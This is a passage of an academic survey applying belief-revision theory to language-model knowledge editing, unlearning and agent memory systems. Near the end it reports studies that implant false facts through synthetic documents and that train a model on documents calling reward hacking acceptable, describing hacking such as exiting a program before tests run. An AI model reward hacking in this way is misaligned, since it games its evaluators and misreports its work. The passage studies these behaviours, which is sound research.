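Park, Lim and Choi (2026) ran a version of this test in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* They wrote the belief base into the prompt, so they knew what it contained. In their simplest task, a model has to choose the candidate who has priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. The model reads that A scored 7, B scored 9 and C scored 5, and that B has priority, so it chooses B. In a second message, they then withdraw the statement that B has priority and repeat the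 question. B is still the right choice, because B has the highest score. In a matching set of cases, another candidate has the highest score, so the right answer changes after the withdrawal.

This is a contraction, since the second message withdraws a statement without denying it. It is harder for a language model than for Hansson's agent, because the withdrawn statement and the model's first answer both remain in the conversation.

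The ten models had open weights and between 4 and 32 billion parameters. Before the withdrawal, they chose correctly almost every time. Afterwards, they were right in 93.1% of the cases where the answer should have changed, but in only 46.7% of those where it should have stayed the same. We would expect this pattern from a model that sometimes avoids whichever candidate has lost priority. Some of the written reasoning shows this mistake, with the model comparing only the other two candidates after candidate S lost priority. The models also differed widely, with Qwen3-14B keeping the right answer 17.1% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 91.1%.

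Two sets of logic problems gave similar results, though the models' initial accuracy on them was much lower. On FOLIO, which uses first-order logic, the models were right 30.9% of the time when the answer should have stayed the same and 81.3% when it should have changed. On ProofWriter, the figures were 28.6% and 42.3%. On bAbI, where the task is to keep track of a changing situation, the models were more accurate when the answer should have stayed the same (64.5%) than when it should have changed (56.4%).

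Letting the models write a short piece of reasoning raised accuracy on the candidate task from 46.7% to 74.5% in the cases where the answer should have stayed the same. Telling them to review the remaining evidence helped less, adding 3.2 percentage points on average across the four tasks. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned five models on the candidate task, which brought them to around 99% on that task but added only 2 to 6 points on the others. They leave open whether the training taught the models to reassess evidence or to recognise a type of question.

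We can also use these numbers to judge how far to trust the test. On the candidate task, the answer moved in 53% of the cases where it had other support and in at least 93% of those where it had none. When an answer moves, the odds that it depended on what was withdrawn should therefore rise by less than a factor of two. It is more informative when an answer stays, which happened in 47% of the cases with other support and at most 7% of those without. Larger models may well do better, but an evaluator who wants to use the test on one should first try it on prompts where she knows the answer.

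### Facts that move together in the weights

Nobody knows the base in advance when the facts are in the weights. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, looked inside unedited models for signs of which facts an edit would disturb. Their measure, CLaRE, starts from a prompt such as "The place of birth of Audrey Hepburn is". They record the hidden state h at the last token of the subject, in the deepest of the layers that earlier experiments had identified as important for recalling facts. The score for two facts i and j is the cosine of the angle between their hidden states:

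CLaRE(i, j) = (hᵢ · hⱼ) / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖)

A score close to 1 means that the model represents the two facts in nearly the same direction.

Baser and colleagues then edited GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with five methods that change weights. For each model, they took 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and a control fact, and measured how far the edit shifted the model's raw output scores for the control. The rank correlation between this shift and CLaRE was 0.80 to 0.92 across models and methods. For an older measure, which compares the gradients of the two facts, it was 0.39 to 0.69. The true correlations may be lower, because the team chose pairs that covered a wide range of shifts, which tends to raise a correlation. Their layer-by-layer analysis of the same pairs also gives only 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama 3.

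Even so, CLaRE predicts fairly well which facts will change together, and most of the connections it finds are not logical. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's British citizenship has a score above 0.7 with 1,257 of the 11,427 facts in the collection, but a person who learned that she was not British would not revise that many other beliefs. One cluster contains 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of the links in it connect facts about different subjects.

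Logical support can also hold in only one direction. Given that Paris is in France, the Eiffel Tower's being in Paris implies that it is in France, but the reverse doesn't follow. CLaRE's cosine score for the pair is the same in either order. Logic also often determines what the new answer should be. If Ada's new employer is in Lima, the answer should change from "Oslo" to "Lima", but a measure of how far the output shifted would give the same score to an equally large shift towards "Tuesday".

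Facts can also support each other without being close together in the model, as Coda-Forno and colleagues found for a fact and its reverse.

So if q changes when an editor changes p in the weights, the cause may be support between the two or interference. By the standard of Core-retainment, much of what CLaRE predicts is damage, because the facts that change played no part in any argument for the replaced belief. Baser and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational and recommend using it to decide which facts to protect during an edit. That use doesn't require a view about which facts support which.

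### Do the weights contain separate beliefs at all?

These clusters may be so large because the weights don't store facts separately. Facts about very different subjects pass through the same matrices, so changing the weights to revise one fact can alter many others. Some of the research that Baser and colleagues review describes knowledge as spread over circuits with many components. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (2026) reports that a panel at a 2026 summit on data infrastructure for AI argued that memory in a model's parameters cannot be explained, and that explanation requires symbols with clear meanings. If the weights have no separate entries, they may contain no list of basic beliefs.

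Storage may be less diffuse than this suggests, but the evidence shows only that some regions matter more than others for recalling facts. CLaRE predicted the effects of edits best, or within one percentage point of best, at the layers where earlier experiments had located factual recall. Editors can also change the answer to one question without changing most others. Even so, a single region can hold thousands of overlapping facts.

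A better reply is that a belief base doesn't have to be a part of the agent. We attribute the base {p, q} to Abe because of how his beliefs change when he learns that p is false, not because anyone has found it in his brain. We could attribute a base to a language model on the same grounds.

Edits can identify a model's belief base only if its beliefs change in much the same way whichever method an editor uses to change the belief p. Otherwise the pattern of changes reflects the method rather than the model. However, Shi's models drew far more consequences from the same new facts after LEGIBLE than after ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have made the edit only partially, but to exclude it for that reason, we would need a way to recognise a complete edit without already assuming which consequences should follow. For now, it seems safer to attribute a base to a model together with an editing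 method than to the weights alone.

Hase and colleagues discuss two further objections, which concern whether a model has beliefs of its own to revise. The first is that a language model is like a database. A database stores what people put in it and has no aim of its own to be truthful or consistent. If two entries conflict, the people who built it are at fault. On this view, we shouldn't expect a model to adjust its other answers after an edit.

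Hase and colleagues reply that training with human feedback gives models a goal beyond storing text, because it rewards truthful and consistent answers to some extent. They also cite Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), who found that models sometimes learn more from data that has proved informative than from noisy data. But nobody knows how far this training has made models aim at truth rather than just store text.

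The objection that a language model is a database weakens the claim that models are believers more than it weakens the case for belief bases. Hansson's operations need a finite set of sentences and a notion of consequence, and they work the same way whoever carries them out. If the model is a database, the developer has to consolidate the base.

The other objection is that a model simulates many speakers. It learned from text by authors who disagreed, and predicting such text well requires inferring who is speaking and what that person would say. Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that beliefs exist only for the speakers whom the model represents in a given context. Typical edits provide no context, so it isn't clear whose beliefs they change. If an edit works with one prompt and fails with another, the second prompt may have led the model to represent a different speaker.

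The main reply is again that training with human feedback pushes a model towards a single, fairly coherent view of the world. Hofweber and colleagues argue that training for truth can be enough for a model to have beliefs of its own. Hase and colleagues accept that this may be true of current chatbots, but point out that failed edits are still hard to diagnose, because the editing method may be at fault, the model may be bad at staying consistent, or it may still be imitating its sources.

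In terms of belief bases, a simulator has one base for each speaker. The test is still meaningful, but it is harder to run. An evaluator can fix the speaker, for instance by always addressing the model as an assistant that answers truthfully, and attribute the base only to that speaker. If she repeats the test with other speakers and q depends on p in the same way each time, she has some evidence that the speakers share a base.

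### Editors that keep their facts outside the weights

External memories avoid most of these difficulties because they store the belief base explicitly. SERAC, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues published in 2022, stores each edit as an entry and leaves the original model unchanged. A classifier determines whether any entry is relevant to a question. If one is, a small second model answers using that entry. Otherwise, the original model answers. In-context editing is simpler because the editor just puts the new fact in the prompt.

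MeLLo, published by Zexuan Zhong and colleagues in 2023, handles questions that depend on several facts by having the model break them into parts and answer each part. After each answer, it retrieves the most similar entry from the memory, and if the two conflict, the model uses the entry instead. An editor who records Messi's move to Miami therefore doesn't have to record his new league too, because the model works it out each time somebody asks. The memory then contains only basic beliefs, so it has no derived beliefs that could become outdated.

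Memory systems for AI agents are the successors of these editors. They record what users say and what the agent does over weeks or months. Some merge related facts, some link notes to each other, and some store the period during which each fact was true. Unlike MeLLo, they often store conclusions alongside the facts they came from.

### Repairing a finite set of answers

Another group of systems makes a base out of the model's own answers and then repairs it. *BeliefBank* (2021) collects a model's answers to a list of true-or-false questions, each with the model's confidence, and adds constraints such as "if something is a dog, it is an animal". A solver then looks for the set of labels with the lowest total cost:

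cost = (sum of the penalties for violated constraints) + λ · (sum of the confidences of flipped answers)

λ is a number learned from separate data. It sets how reluctant the solver is to overrule the model.

Suppose the model's answers are that a poodle is a dog, with confidence 0.9, and that a poodle is not an animal, with confidence 0.6. Let λ be 1 and the penalty for violating the constraint that dogs are animals also be 1. The total penalty is 1 for keeping both answers, 0.9 for flipping the answer about dogs, and 0.6 for flipping the answer about animals. The solver therefore records that a poodle is an animal.

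This is close to consolidation. The two answers and the constraint form a kernel, and the solver breaks it where the penalty is lowest, so the confidences serve as an incision function. But consolidation only removes sentences, whereas the solver replaces an answer with its negation, because every sentence on the list must be either true or false. Unlike consolidation, the solver may also leave a contradiction in place. If the penalty for violating the constraint were 0.5, changing neither answer would incur the lowest penalty.

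BeliefBank also puts relevant beliefs from the bank in the prompt and has the model answer questions again, so that the model's earlier answers can correct later ones.

ConCoRD, described in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022), gets its constraints from a second model trained to predict whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. In effect, it replaces Cn with the second model's estimate of what follows, so any mistakes in that estimate carry over into the repair.

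REFLEX, the system in *Language Models with Rationality* (2023), also collects the reasons for beliefs. It works backwards from each possible answer to a question, asking the model what premises would support that answer and whether it believes them. This produces a graph of beliefs and the inferences between them, and a constraint solver then minimises the contradictions in the graph. Consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points without loss of accuracy. Unlike BeliefBank's list, the graph shows which beliefs the model offers as support for others, but a reason the model gives when asked may not be the one that produced its answer.

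All three systems leave the model's weights unchanged. The repaired answers exist only in the added layer, so anyone who asks the model the same questions directly will get the old contradictory answers.

### An agent memory with AGM postulates

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Young Bin Park, 2026) applies Hansson's theory directly to an agent's memory. Its system, Kumiho, stores each belief as an item with a series of unchangeable versions. A movable tag marks the current version, and the belief base is the contents of all tagged versions. To revise a belief, the agent writes a new version, links it to the one it replaces, and moves the tag. The old version stays in the records, where an auditor can find it, but ordinary searches skip it.

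In Park's example, the memory contains "the client prefers warm tones" and a decision to use an earth-tone palette, with a link recording that the decision depends on the preference. When the client changes her mind, the agent adds "prefers cool tones" and moves the tag. The system then follows the link and reports that the palette may need review. The agent decides what to do.

Park claims that these operations satisfy the basic AGM postulates for revision except Closure, and that they satisfy Relevance and Core-retainment for contraction. Recovery fails, as it does for Hansson's bases, and Park defends the failure on similar grounds. An automated test of 49 scenarios found no violation of the postulates Park claims.

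Several of the proofs fail, however. The logic treats each entry as an unanalysed atom, and no atom contradicts any other. This makes Consistency easy to satisfy, but it also makes "prefers cool tones" consistent with "prefers warm tones". Vacuity requires the agent to give up nothing when the new sentence is consistent with the base. Kumiho gives up "prefers warm tones", so Park's own example violates Vacuity. To fix this, the logic would need a rule that a client has only one current preference, and Park says the logic cannot express such rules.

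Contraction has a similar problem. When the agent withdraws a sentence A, the system drops every version that contains A, so it also drops the other sentences in those versions. Core-retainment allows dropping those sentences only if they helped to imply A. Park admits in the proof that they did not, but treats being stored together as a sufficient connection. (Park's version of Relevance also omits the requirement that makes it stronger than Core-retainment.) Core-retainment is not violated if each version holds a single belief, which Park allows.

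The system also looks only for entries that state A outright. If one entry is B and another is "B implies A", both remain, and A still follows. Hansson would count this contraction as a violation of Success. Park excludes such cases to keep the system fast, and they cannot arise if every entry is an unrelated atom. But the entries are summaries in English, and the language model that reads them can draw conclusions from two of them together, as with Ada's clinic and her hepatitis.

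Kumiho does usefully record which decisions depend on which beliefs, something the postulates don't cover. The design in *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) similarly marks dependent topics for revision when one field changes. In *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) warn that a claim about a user can stay active after the evidence for it has gone. They consider it an open question how reliably such systems pass changes on.

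### Finding out which memories depend on which

The accuracy of the links in Kumiho depends on whoever records them. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents StateGraph, a system meant to recover such links from an agent's history. In the paper's main example, the agent has stored that the user is free on Friday afternoon and that a review at 3pm is feasible, and it is about to schedule the review. The user then mentions a flight on Friday afternoon. This contradicts the first entry but not the second, so a system that corrects only contradicted entries will still book the review.

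StateGraph works as follows:

1. It identifies the memories that the new information directly contradicts or updates.
2. It looks for pairs of memories that might be connected, for example because they concern the same task or because the user said "so we can".
3. For each pair, it asks a language model whether the second memory would still hold if the first were no longer valid and all other evidence stayed the same. The dependence is strict if the second would fail and weak if the first merely contributes to its support.
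4. If a memory fails, the system marks those that strictly depend on it as out of date, unless they have independent support. It then repeats this step for whatever depends on them. Memories that depend only weakly, and have no other support, become uncertain.

Step 3 poses the Abe and Bob test to a language model as a thought experiment about each pair. The rest of StateGraph resembles truth maintenance, except that its justifications are guesses.

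Wang and colleagues wrote 50 test cases, some with chains of three or more dependencies. They scored each system on whether it withdrew the right memories, using F1, which penalises both missed and needless withdrawals. StateGraph scored 79.5 out of 100. CUPMem, an earlier memory system that also tries to pass changes on, scored 64.3, and a language model given the whole history in its prompt scored 59.5. On the longest chains, StateGraph scored 75.1 and CUPMem 49.1.

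Without the check for independent support, the rate at which StateGraph withdrew memories that should have stayed rose from 5.2% to 21.0%. This fits the retraction study, where models often abandoned a conclusion because one of its supports had gone. A weakness of StateGraph is that the same language model proposes the links, tests them and looks for other support, so a mistake at one stage may recur at the next. StateGraph's final set of links scored only 61.7 when compared with the correct ones. The benchmark is small, and StateGraph's designers also built it and ran no significance tests, so the exact margins mean little.

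### When memory and weights disagree

A model that reads an external memory still has everything it learned in training, so the combined system has two bases, which can contradict each other. Suppose the memory lists Vega as Ada's employer, while the weights still contain the old facts that she works for Orion and that she works in Oslo. The system will answer "Vega" when asked who employs Ada, because it finds the entry in memory. But it may find no entry about a city when asked where she works, and answer "Oslo". A solver that examines only the memory will find nothing to repair, because the contradiction is between one sentence in the memory and several in the weights.

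Retrieving the right entry doesn't guarantee that the model will use it correctly. On a benchmark of 401 questions about long conversations, Kumiho found the relevant memory for 395, but the final answer was right for only 93.3% of the questions. Park attributes 78% of the failures to the answering model, which made something up even though it had been given the correct memory. When the benchmark's authors repeated the test, accuracy was in the mid-80s. *Operative Contexts* distinguishes what an agent has stored from the information that guides its behaviour. An evaluator can't determine how the model will behave with its memory connected by reading the memory and questioning the model separately.

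Designers could make the memory override the weights whenever they conflict. This is sensible if the memory is more recent and more reliable, but the system will then believe anything anyone writes into it. Hase and colleagues point out that users of public chatbots will sometimes supply false information, and a model may do better to doubt it.

Contraction is harder to carry out than revision. Suppose somebody deletes the entry about Vega from the memory because it was unreliable. Deleting a sentence from a base should give the agent no new beliefs, but here the system goes back to answering "Orion" from its weights, so the deletion acts as a revision in favour of the old belief. Deleting a private fact from the memory likewise achieves little if the model also learned it in training.

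To prevent this, the memory would have to record that Ada's employer is unknown, or that she no longer works for Orion. The 2026 summit panel similarly recommended that agents represent what they know to be false as well as what they know to be true. A note that the employer is unknown goes further, because it describes the agent's knowledge rather than Ada. Hansson's agent needs no such note because it has only one base.

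## What does it mean for an edit to succeed?

In AGM, a revision by p succeeds if the resulting belief set contains p, and a contraction by p succeeds if the resulting set does not contain p, unless p is a tautology. Membership is enough only because the set is deductively closed, meaning that it contains everything its members entail. Getting a language model to say that gelato comes from Portugal achieves much less, because the model may not accept what that claim entails.

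### Three things that closure merges

Let A be the belief base of an edited model, and Inf(A) the conclusions it actually draws from A. "The model now believes p" could mean any of three things:

- The model stores p: p ∈ A.
- p follows for the model: p ∈ Inf(A).
- The model uses p as a premise: Inf(A) contains sentences that follow from p together with the model's other beliefs, but not from those other beliefs alone.

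Because a belief set K is deductively closed (K = Cn(K)), these conditions are equivalent: K contains p, p follows from K, and K contains everything that p helps to imply.

A model can store a fact, answer with it, or reason from it without doing the other two. A memory system may have the entry "Ada's employer is Vega" but fail to retrieve it and still answer "Orion". If it does retrieve the entry, it may conclude that Ada works in Lima without having any entry about her city. Shi's fine-tuned models could state claims such as that gelato comes from Portugal, but often could not use them to answer further questions. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes the same failure in a model that can name the new prime minister after an edit, but not the prime minister's party.

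A model may also use p without asserting it, though this sounds odder. This may happen after unlearning, in which developers try to make a model forget something. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested several ways of recovering supposedly forgotten facts. With five unlearning methods, multi-hop questions recovered more than direct questions did on most of the models. The models may have stopped giving the fact when asked for it but still used it to answer other questions. They may also have stored some of the multi-hop answers separately, in which case they weren't using the forgotten fact for those answers.

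### What the usual scores measure

The scores that editing researchers use match the three senses fairly well. Efficacy is closest to storage. It is measured with the same prompt used in the edit, so it mainly shows that the change took hold, but it doesn't distinguish a stored fact from a derived one. Paraphrase generalisation tests whether p follows under more than one prompt, which is part of what stable assertion requires. Accuracy on consequences tests whether the model uses p as a premise.

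A model can do well on the first two and still choose its old answer over the new one. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three methods, then asked it multiple-choice questions that offered both answers, sometimes with "uncertain" as a third option. The edited models chose the new answer much less often than their usual scores would suggest. One wrote "DC Universe", as the editor intended, but chose the old answer, "New Gods", when offered both. RLEdit, one of the three methods, made the new answer thousands of times as probable as the old one on a typical question, but this advantage did not carry over to the multiple-choice test.

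By the standard of stable assertion, a model that switches back to its old answer when given a list of options doesn't believe p. The list may remind the model of that answer, but it only changes the format and gives no argument against p.

Methods also differ greatly in how well the edited model can use a new fact. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) scored models on comparing, counting, sorting and other reasoning with edited facts, without letting them write out their steps. ROME, which Meng and colleagues used to change where a model places the Space Needle, averaged 27.5 out of 100, and AlphaEdit averaged 43.2. Models trained on multi-hop reasoning about the new facts averaged 77.9.

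### How deeply models believe implanted facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, propose a broader test called belief depth. They ask whether a model applies an implanted fact in tasks that involve it only indirectly, whether its belief survives scrutiny and argument, and whether its internal representation of the fact resembles that of a true statement. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that the standard temperature for baking a cake is 450°F, when it is really 350°F.

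They compared three methods, each starting from a long description of a world in which the fact is true. The first was a system prompt, the most effective of twenty that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. The second was AlphaEdit, applied to the description clause by clause. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook pages, that agreed with the description, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

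The researchers tested whether the models used the false temperature by asking them to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Across the 24 facts, models with the prompt or the document training generally used each fact in their reasoning unless it was blatantly false. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without the others.

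These tests can't fully distinguish a model that infers a fact's consequences from one that has stored them. The description includes likely implications of the fact, so some of the documents may state them, and a model trained on those documents wouldn't have to infer them. The difference would matter if the editor later restored the temperature to 350°F, because a stored consequence could remain, as "Ada works in Oslo" did. Estimates several steps removed from the fact are better evidence of inference, because the documents are less likely to contain them.

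Slocum and colleagues tested whether models kept an implanted fact under scrutiny. They told the models that they had just been trained on something false, asked them to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave the fact up, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Giving a Qwen model up to 1,200 tokens to think critically made almost no difference. The main exceptions were facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

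AGM's Success postulate does not require p to resist later revisions. Whether p survives the next revision depends on the selection function. Resistance has both benefits and drawbacks for an editor, since a correction may itself need correcting later.

An edited model may return to its old belief because the edit leaves the reasons for that belief in place. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that edited models tended to return to their original opinions when challenged. Even unchallenged, they often gave no evidence for the new opinion or gave evidence against it. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses a harsher challenge, a prompt that questions the new answer, asserts the old one and apologises for the confusion before asking again. An unedited belief might not survive that prompt either, so an edit's score on this test means little unless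 the evaluator also tests unedited facts.

The evidence from inside the models is harder to interpret. Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, to separate true statements from false ones. After prompting or document training, the probe classified most of the implanted facts as true, but not the most blatant falsehoods. They then trained stricter probes on a smaller model with 20 true and 20 false implanted facts. These probes identified most of the false ones but missed the most plausible of those implanted by document training. The researchers caution that a model may represent a statement differently without disbelieving it.

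A belief can also pass the behavioural tests without having the effect the editor wanted. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task, for instance by making a program exit before its tests run. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in unrelated ways, but a training prompt that calls the hacking acceptable can prevent the wider misbehaviour. The study tested whether the documents could also prevent it.

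The model came to express the belief, apply it to related questions and defend it in debate. But once it had learned to reward hack, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for a model that had never seen the documents. Another set of documents did have the intended effect. It linked reward hacking with consequentialist ethics, a connection the original model did not make, and after the same training the model gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that document training of this size can add a new association but can't reliably override an old one.

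Like Abe and Bob, an edited model and a genuine believer may give the same answers now but respond differently to what they learn next. The comparison is loose, because training by reward does not give the model a sentence to believe, and "reward hacking is acceptable" is closer to a norm than a fact. The experiment also used only one model.

### Removing a fact and whatever implies it

For contraction, Success requires that p no longer follow from what remains, so deleting the sentence p may not be enough. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, make the same demand of unlearning. They represent what a model knows as a set of facts, here called A, and add a set R of rules such as:

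(X, husband, Z) ∧ (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

The deductive closure Ω(A, R) is the smallest set that contains A and to which the rules add nothing further. Suppose that a method for unlearning p actually removes the set of facts U. It deeply unlearns p if

p ∉ Ω(A \ U, R)

In their example, p is "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross". A model that loses only this sentence still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, so anyone who extracts those two facts can apply the rule and recover p.

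If we write A÷p for A \ U and replace Cn with Ω, this is Success for base contraction. Tautologies need no exception because every rule has a premise, so nothing follows from an empty set of facts. Ω is monotonic, and it is compact because every derivation uses finitely many facts, so Hansson and Wassermann's theorem about contraction with weak inference applies to it.

The rules in Ω describe what a person would reasonably infer, and these inferences are not all valid in classical logic. Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage, and then both premises of the rule would be true and its conclusion false. Someone trying to protect private information has to worry about such inferences too.

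A good removal also takes out no more than it needs to. U is a minimal deep unlearning set if removing U deeply unlearns p but removing any proper subset of U does not. Removing such a set leaves a remainder, which is a maximal subset of A that does not imply p. To prove this, let U ⊆ A be a minimal deep unlearning set and let X = A \ U.

1. X ⊆ A by construction.
2. p ∉ Ω(X, R), because removing U deeply unlearns p.
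3. Suppose that X ⊂ Y ⊆ A, and let V = A \ Y. Since Y contains all of X and at least one member of U, V is a proper subset of U. Removing V therefore does not deeply unlearn p, so p ∈ Ω(A \ V, R) = Ω(Y, R).

These are the three conditions for a remainder. The same steps in reverse show that everything outside a remainder forms a minimal deep unlearning set.

A method that removed exactly one minimal set would thus perform a maxichoice contraction, but it would still have to choose which set to remove. Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts in their dataset. In the example, the model could forget either who Camila's husband is or who Wyatt's father is, and there is no logical reason to prefer one to the other.

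To score real methods, Wu and colleagues find the minimal set U* that the method came closest to removing. Recall is the share of U* that the model lost:

recall = |U ∩ U*| / |U*|

Accuracy is the share of the facts outside U* that the model kept. Since Ω is monotonic, p stops following only if U contains an entire minimal set, which means a recall of 1. With a recall of 0.8, p still follows and Success fails. The score is useful all the same, because it distinguishes a near miss from a complete one, which the postulate can't do. (In practice, the researchers approximate recall with a random search for minimal sets, because finding the best one can be computationally intractable.)

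The researchers invented a family network of 100 people, with 400 facts about family relationships, 300 facts about birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules for deriving relationships. They trained four models on these facts (GPT2-XL, Phi-1.5, Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b) and tried to remove each of 55 family facts separately, using four unlearning methods. No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any model.

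Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the target less likely, came closest. On Llama2-7b, its recall was 0.75 when accuracy was at least 0.8. It could remove the target sentence alone without much damage, but deeply unlearning one fact could require the model to lose more than ten facts. These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small and the larger ones generally did better. The idea of deep unlearning is still used, for instance in *GONE* (2026), a benchmark that builds two- and three-hop chains around the facts to forget.

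### Choosing which supporting facts to remove

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, present a method for choosing among the supporting facts. They call it DUMIC and tested it in September 2026 on two much larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. Suppose the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which one can infer from the facts that Arthur is Ron's father and that Arthur is Ginny's father. DUMIC proceeds in three stages:

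1. Path search. It asks the model for facts about Ron and collects the people and things mentioned in the answer. It adds others that the answer omits but that a decoding technique called the Jacobian lens finds in the model's intermediate layers. For each candidate, it asks the model what relation, if any, connects it to Ron. It then repeats the process from the new entities until a path reaches Ginny or becomes too long.
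2. Pruning. Another language model judges whether the facts on each path together support the target, and DUMIC discards the paths that fail. It also keeps only facts that the original model confidently gets right in a multiple-choice question.
3. Minimum cut. The remaining facts form a graph that connects Ron to Ginny. Each fact has a weight equal to the model's confidence in it. DUMIC finds the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every path.

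An ordinary unlearning method then trains the model to forget these facts and the target.

The cut acts as an incision function. The supporting paths correspond to kernels, the target sentence is a kernel by itself, and DUMIC removes at least one fact from each. Because every weight is positive, the lightest cut contains no unnecessary facts, so the facts left form a remainder with respect to the graph. Falappa and Simari (2002), in *On the logic of theory change*, showed how to define an incision function from a selection function, which chooses among remainders. DUMIC goes in the opposite direction, since its cut determines the remainder.

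Logic alone does not determine which beliefs to give up. The weights favour giving up those the model is least confident in, which should limit the loss of knowledge but does not identify which facts are sensitive.

The correspondence with kernels is not perfect. A path may include a fact that the inference doesn't need, and some arguments depend on facts that don't lie on any path between the two people. DUMIC also makes a separate cut for each target, so when there are many targets, it may remove more than a package contraction, which considers them together, would require.

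Wang and colleagues took their facts from the Harry Potter novels and, for each model, targeted the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths. They compared DUMIC with two simpler policies. The first removes only the targets. The second also removes every supporting fact the search found, which corresponds to full meet contraction because it gives up every sentence that belongs to any kernel. Gemma had to forget 100 facts under the first policy, 639 under the second and 232 under DUMIC.

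Their effectiveness score measures how far the supporting paths have broken down. A path counts as fully broken if the model gets any of its facts wrong. Otherwise, its score is the proportion by which the model's confidence in the path's weakest fact has fallen. Local accuracy is the share of neighbouring facts on which the model gives the same answer as before. The table gives the results for NPO-GDR, which makes the unwanted answers less likely while training the model on facts it should keep.

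| Model | Score | Targets only | All supporting facts | DUMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | Effectiveness | 0.387 | 0.999 | 0.583 |
| Gemma4-31B | Local accuracy | 0.926 | 0.196 | 0.844 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Effectiveness | 0.555 | 0.947 | 0.883 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Local accuracy | 0.948 | 0.613 | 0.891 |

The fall in local accuracy is mostly training damage rather than an effect of full meet contraction. The neighbouring facts exclude the target and its supporting facts, so none of them belongs to a kernel for that target, and even full meet contraction would keep them. (Some may support one of the other 99 targets, in which case losing them is legitimate.) Plain gradient ascent on all the supporting facts reduced both Gemma's local accuracy and its score on a general reasoning test to zero, which no contraction could explain.

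Training damage also inflates the effectiveness score. Removing only the targets cleanly would leave most supporting paths intact and score close to zero. On Qwen, targets-only training scored between 0.555 and 0.839, depending on the unlearning method, probably because it also harmed the supporting facts. In a control experiment, Wang and colleagues enlarged the targets-only training set to the size of DUMIC's. This removed between a third and three quarters of DUMIC's advantage on Qwen, depending on the method. DUMIC kept an advantage of 0.033 to 0.167, so the choice of facts matters, but it also had lower local accuracy with all five methods.

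One result on Gemma is impossible on a purely logical account, where removing more facts from a base can't leave more ways to derive the target fact. With a version of gradient ascent that also trains on facts to keep, removing all the supporting facts scored 0.208 for effectiveness, while DUMIC, which removes only some of them, scored 0.491.

DUMIC also can't deliberately cut a path it hasn't found, and a target still follows if even one path to it survives. It found at least one supporting path for 93% of the targets on Gemma and 96% on Qwen. But on Gemma it found only 1,376 paths, while a search of a reference graph built from the novels found 2,794. The method became less effective with more targets, and its average on Qwen fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that poorer coverage of the additional targets may be part of the reason.

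### Whose conclusions count, and how many attempts

Both the rules in R and the judge in DUMIC determine what counts as following from the remaining facts. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, make this choice an explicit part of their definition. A method unlearns p to degree γ if

f(G, p) ≤ γ

G is what the model still knows, f measures how strongly a particular judge could infer p from G, and γ is the highest value of f we will tolerate. In their tests, the judge was a separate language model that saw the supporting facts the unlearned model had kept and rated, from 0 to 5, how certainly those facts implied the target. In most settings, the measured effectiveness of unlearning was at least 20% lower than when they tested the target alone.

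For instance, one model had become unsure that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it still associated the firm with Brookfield Office Properties and knew that this company owns Brookfield Place, so the judge could guess that the firm created it. This inference isn't deductively valid, so the two facts are compatible with success if success means that p ∉ Cn(A÷p), but not if it means that a well-informed reader can't work p out.

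Whoever judges an edit is also a different reasoner from the model. When an editor adds a fact, success usually depends on what the edited model will conclude, but when she removes one, it depends on what anyone questioning the model could conclude from its answers.

A stronger reasoner makes it easier for an addition to succeed and harder for a removal to succeed. Suppose Inf₁ is weaker than Inf₂, meaning that Inf₁(A) ⊆ Inf₂(A) for every base A. If p ∈ Inf₁(A), then p ∈ Inf₂(A), so an addition that succeeds for the weaker reasoner also succeeds for the stronger one. If p ∉ Inf₂(A), then p ∉ Inf₁(A), so a removal that succeeds for the stronger reasoner also succeeds for the weaker one. An editor should therefore test additions with the least computation the model will have when it is used, and removals with the most that anyone is likely to apply.

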